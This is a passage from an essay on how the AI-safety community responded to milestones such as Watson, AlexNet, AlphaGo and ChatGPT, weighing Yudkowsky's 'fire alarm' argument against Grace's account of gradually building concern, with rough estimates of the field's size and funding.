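People were largely right that Watson's methods would not lead to AGI, but that does not show they reasoned well. Most AI milestones do not lead to AGI, so someone who dismisses every one of them will usually be right.

A correct dismissal is slight evidence of poor reasoning. A careful judge might dismiss unimportant milestones 90 percent of the time, while a careless one dismisses everything. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely and then see one unimportant milestone dismissed, the chance that we are dealing with the careful judge falls from 50 to about 47 percent. To tell them apart, we need a milestone that did matter.

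AlexNet is a good test of this question. In autumn 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered this neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Its success persuaded many AI researchers to switch to large neural networks, the approach that eventually produced ChatGPT.

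The most common arguments for dismissing Watson would also have applied to AlexNet, which did only one task, was arguably narrower than Watson, and did not understand pictures in any deep sense. The historical argument would have been particularly misleading, because neural networks were already on Loosemore's list of disappointments.

Yudkowsky described a better test in his 2017 essay. A success in AI can mean either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than people thought. The first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Telling which explanation is right requires looking at the methods. He thought Deep Blue had mainly shown that a computer could play chess well without techniques that generalised easily. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go champion in 2016, seemed to him to apply relatively general techniques to Go,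 and he changed his views considerably after reading how it worked.

By this test, Watson deserved a fairly small reaction and AlexNet a large one. IBM's developers wrote dozens of separate programs to handle the peculiarities of *Jeopardy!*, while AlexNet learned from examples by a method that researchers soon used for speech, games and translation. But Yudkowsky wrote this six years after Watson's win, when the importance of neural networks was obvious. There is little evidence that the community applied the test consistently in 2011 or 2012.

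The community seems to have been slow to respond to AlexNet. The highlights for 2013 in *Timeline of AI safety* are forecasting research, closer links with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and the launch of two organisations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, is a widely read list of research problems concerning machine learning systems, and it did not appear until 2016. Some people in the community surely noticed AlexNet earlier, and turning an observation into a research agenda takes time, but four years is a long delay for people whose main concern was advanced AI.

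### The "fire alarm" argument

In an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, Yudkowsky argued that no milestone will ever settle whether it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reacted.

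Yudkowsky's explanation was that people fear looking foolish and take one another's calm as a sign of safety. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too.

He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do this for AI. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. If experts can't recognise the last few years before a breakthrough, any sign of one will remain open to dispute. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go, art and passing as human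 in conversation as signs that AGI was imminent, but there was no general agreement that it was imminent after machines did these things.

The essay also defends the weak response to Watson by arguing that the Institute's staff already believed AI was dangerous and were working on the problem, so they needed no alarm. This is reasonable, but people who have decided to act still need to know which kind of AI is likely to arrive, and a milestone can help them choose what to work on.

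Grace (2021), who had introduced the LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*, agreed that people probably underreact to danger when others are watching, but denied that they usually wait for a single alarm, even in real fires. In a filmed repetition of the smoke experiment, the people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even while a fire alarm rang. She argued that when an alarm does help, it may do so by giving cautious people objective evidence to point to, or an excuse to leave without seeming afraid.

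Evidence of a risk, and excuses to worry about it openly, can build up gradually. A summary of Grace's essay on LessWrong, *Beyond fire alarms*, mentions climate change, the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear weapons as risks that people came to take seriously without any single moment when worrying became acceptable. Grace expected concern about AI to grow the same way, through accumulating evidence, discussion, and a few people who spoke early and risked embarrassment.

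Events since 2022 support Grace's account of how concern grows. After ChatGPT's release, governments, journalists and many researchers started to take dangers from AI more seriously, though they still disagreed about how close AGI was. This fits badly with Yudkowsky's prediction that any general panic would be set off by a Hollywood film and unrelated to real progress. His narrower claim, that there would be no sign of approaching AGI that everyone agreed on, has held up better.

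If Grace is right, Watson's win could have been useful without convincing everyone. It could have been one piece of evidence among many, and could have made the subject slightly less embarrassing to raise.

### Four other milestones

A comparison with other famous AI successes seems at first to favour size as the explanation, because the response grew as the community did.

| Milestone | People working on AI risk | What followed |
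|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No dedicated organisation | Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute three years later, with no known link to chess |
| Watson, 2011 | About four at the Institute and a few elsewhere | Talk and publicity |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Much the same | A few new organisations, with no known link to AlexNet |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Perhaps 30 to 100 | New research centres and much larger grants |
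| ChatGPT, 2022 | About 400 | Government institutes, calls for a pause, and rapid growth in policy work |

The early figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* implies that more than 100 people were doing technical work in 2016, but a 2022 estimate put the number below 50. The newer method counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, which exaggerates its early size. One commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic risks from AI.

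Much of the activity on AI risk that followed AlphaGo's most famous match, in March 2016, had started before it. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had spoken publicly about the danger, and OpenAI already existed. The foundation Open Philanthropy chose AI safety as a focus area in 2016. *Timeline of AI safety* lists its 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The MIRI grant was about four times the Singularity Institute's income in 2011. AlphaGo may have made such grants easier to justify, but it did not create the interest behind them.

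ChatGPT's effect is clearer. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter prompted many calls for a pause in AI development, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, and 28 countries signed a declaration at a summit in Britain. By 2025, the number of people working full-time on AI safety had risen from about 400 to about 1,100. Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew fastest, from about 100 people to 500. The British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office, all founded in 2023 or 2024, accounted for about 135 of the 1,100.

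Technical research grew less. Extending the trend from the 2022 estimate gives 484 technical workers in 2025, while the later count was 604. The difference of 120 is a rough upper estimate of how many people ChatGPT added, because some of it comes from organisations that the earlier count had missed. So even a product as famous as ChatGPT may have done more to create an audience for AI safety than to speed up the research.

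The field is probably larger than these counts. Another commenter noticed that each new count had revised the earlier ones upward, and estimated that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher than the latest one, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025. If the latest count is right after all, and the field kept growing at the estimated yearly rates of 21 percent for technical work and 30 percent for the rest, it would have about 1,400 workers in total in 2026.

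Spending is harder to add up because much of it happens inside companies and governments. At a cautious guess of $150,000 each in pay and overheads, the 1,100 people in 2025 would cost $165 million a year, more than 170 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2011. Tallinn alone gave $15 million to $20 million in grants in 2021, much of it for AI safety.

We can't tell from these five cases whether size or judgement mattered more, because the milestones with the strongest responses were also more important than Watson. All five cases fit the rule that a community responds strongly once it has enough people, but they also fit the rule that it responds strongly when a milestone is both important and famous. AlexNet was important, but few people outside AI research had heard of it, so the weak response to it fits the second rule as well as the first.

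The two causes are also hard to separate because each milestone can affect the size of the community that meets the next one. If AlphaGo brought in donors, their money helped pay for some of the 400 people in the field when ChatGPT appeared. Other events can also affect the community's size. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major funders of AI safety earlier in 2022, collapsed that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without the loss of that funding, the field might have grown faster.

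To separate size from importance, we would need a small community that faced something as important and famous as ChatGPT, or a large one that faced a success like Watson's. The second case is easier to find now that the field has more than a thousand people. A good candidate would be a well-publicised AI success whose methods were too specialised to lead anywhere else. If researchers quickly examined it and published their reasons for considering it unimportant, that would suggest size had mattered a great deal in 2011. If they ignored it, judgement would seem the better explanation.
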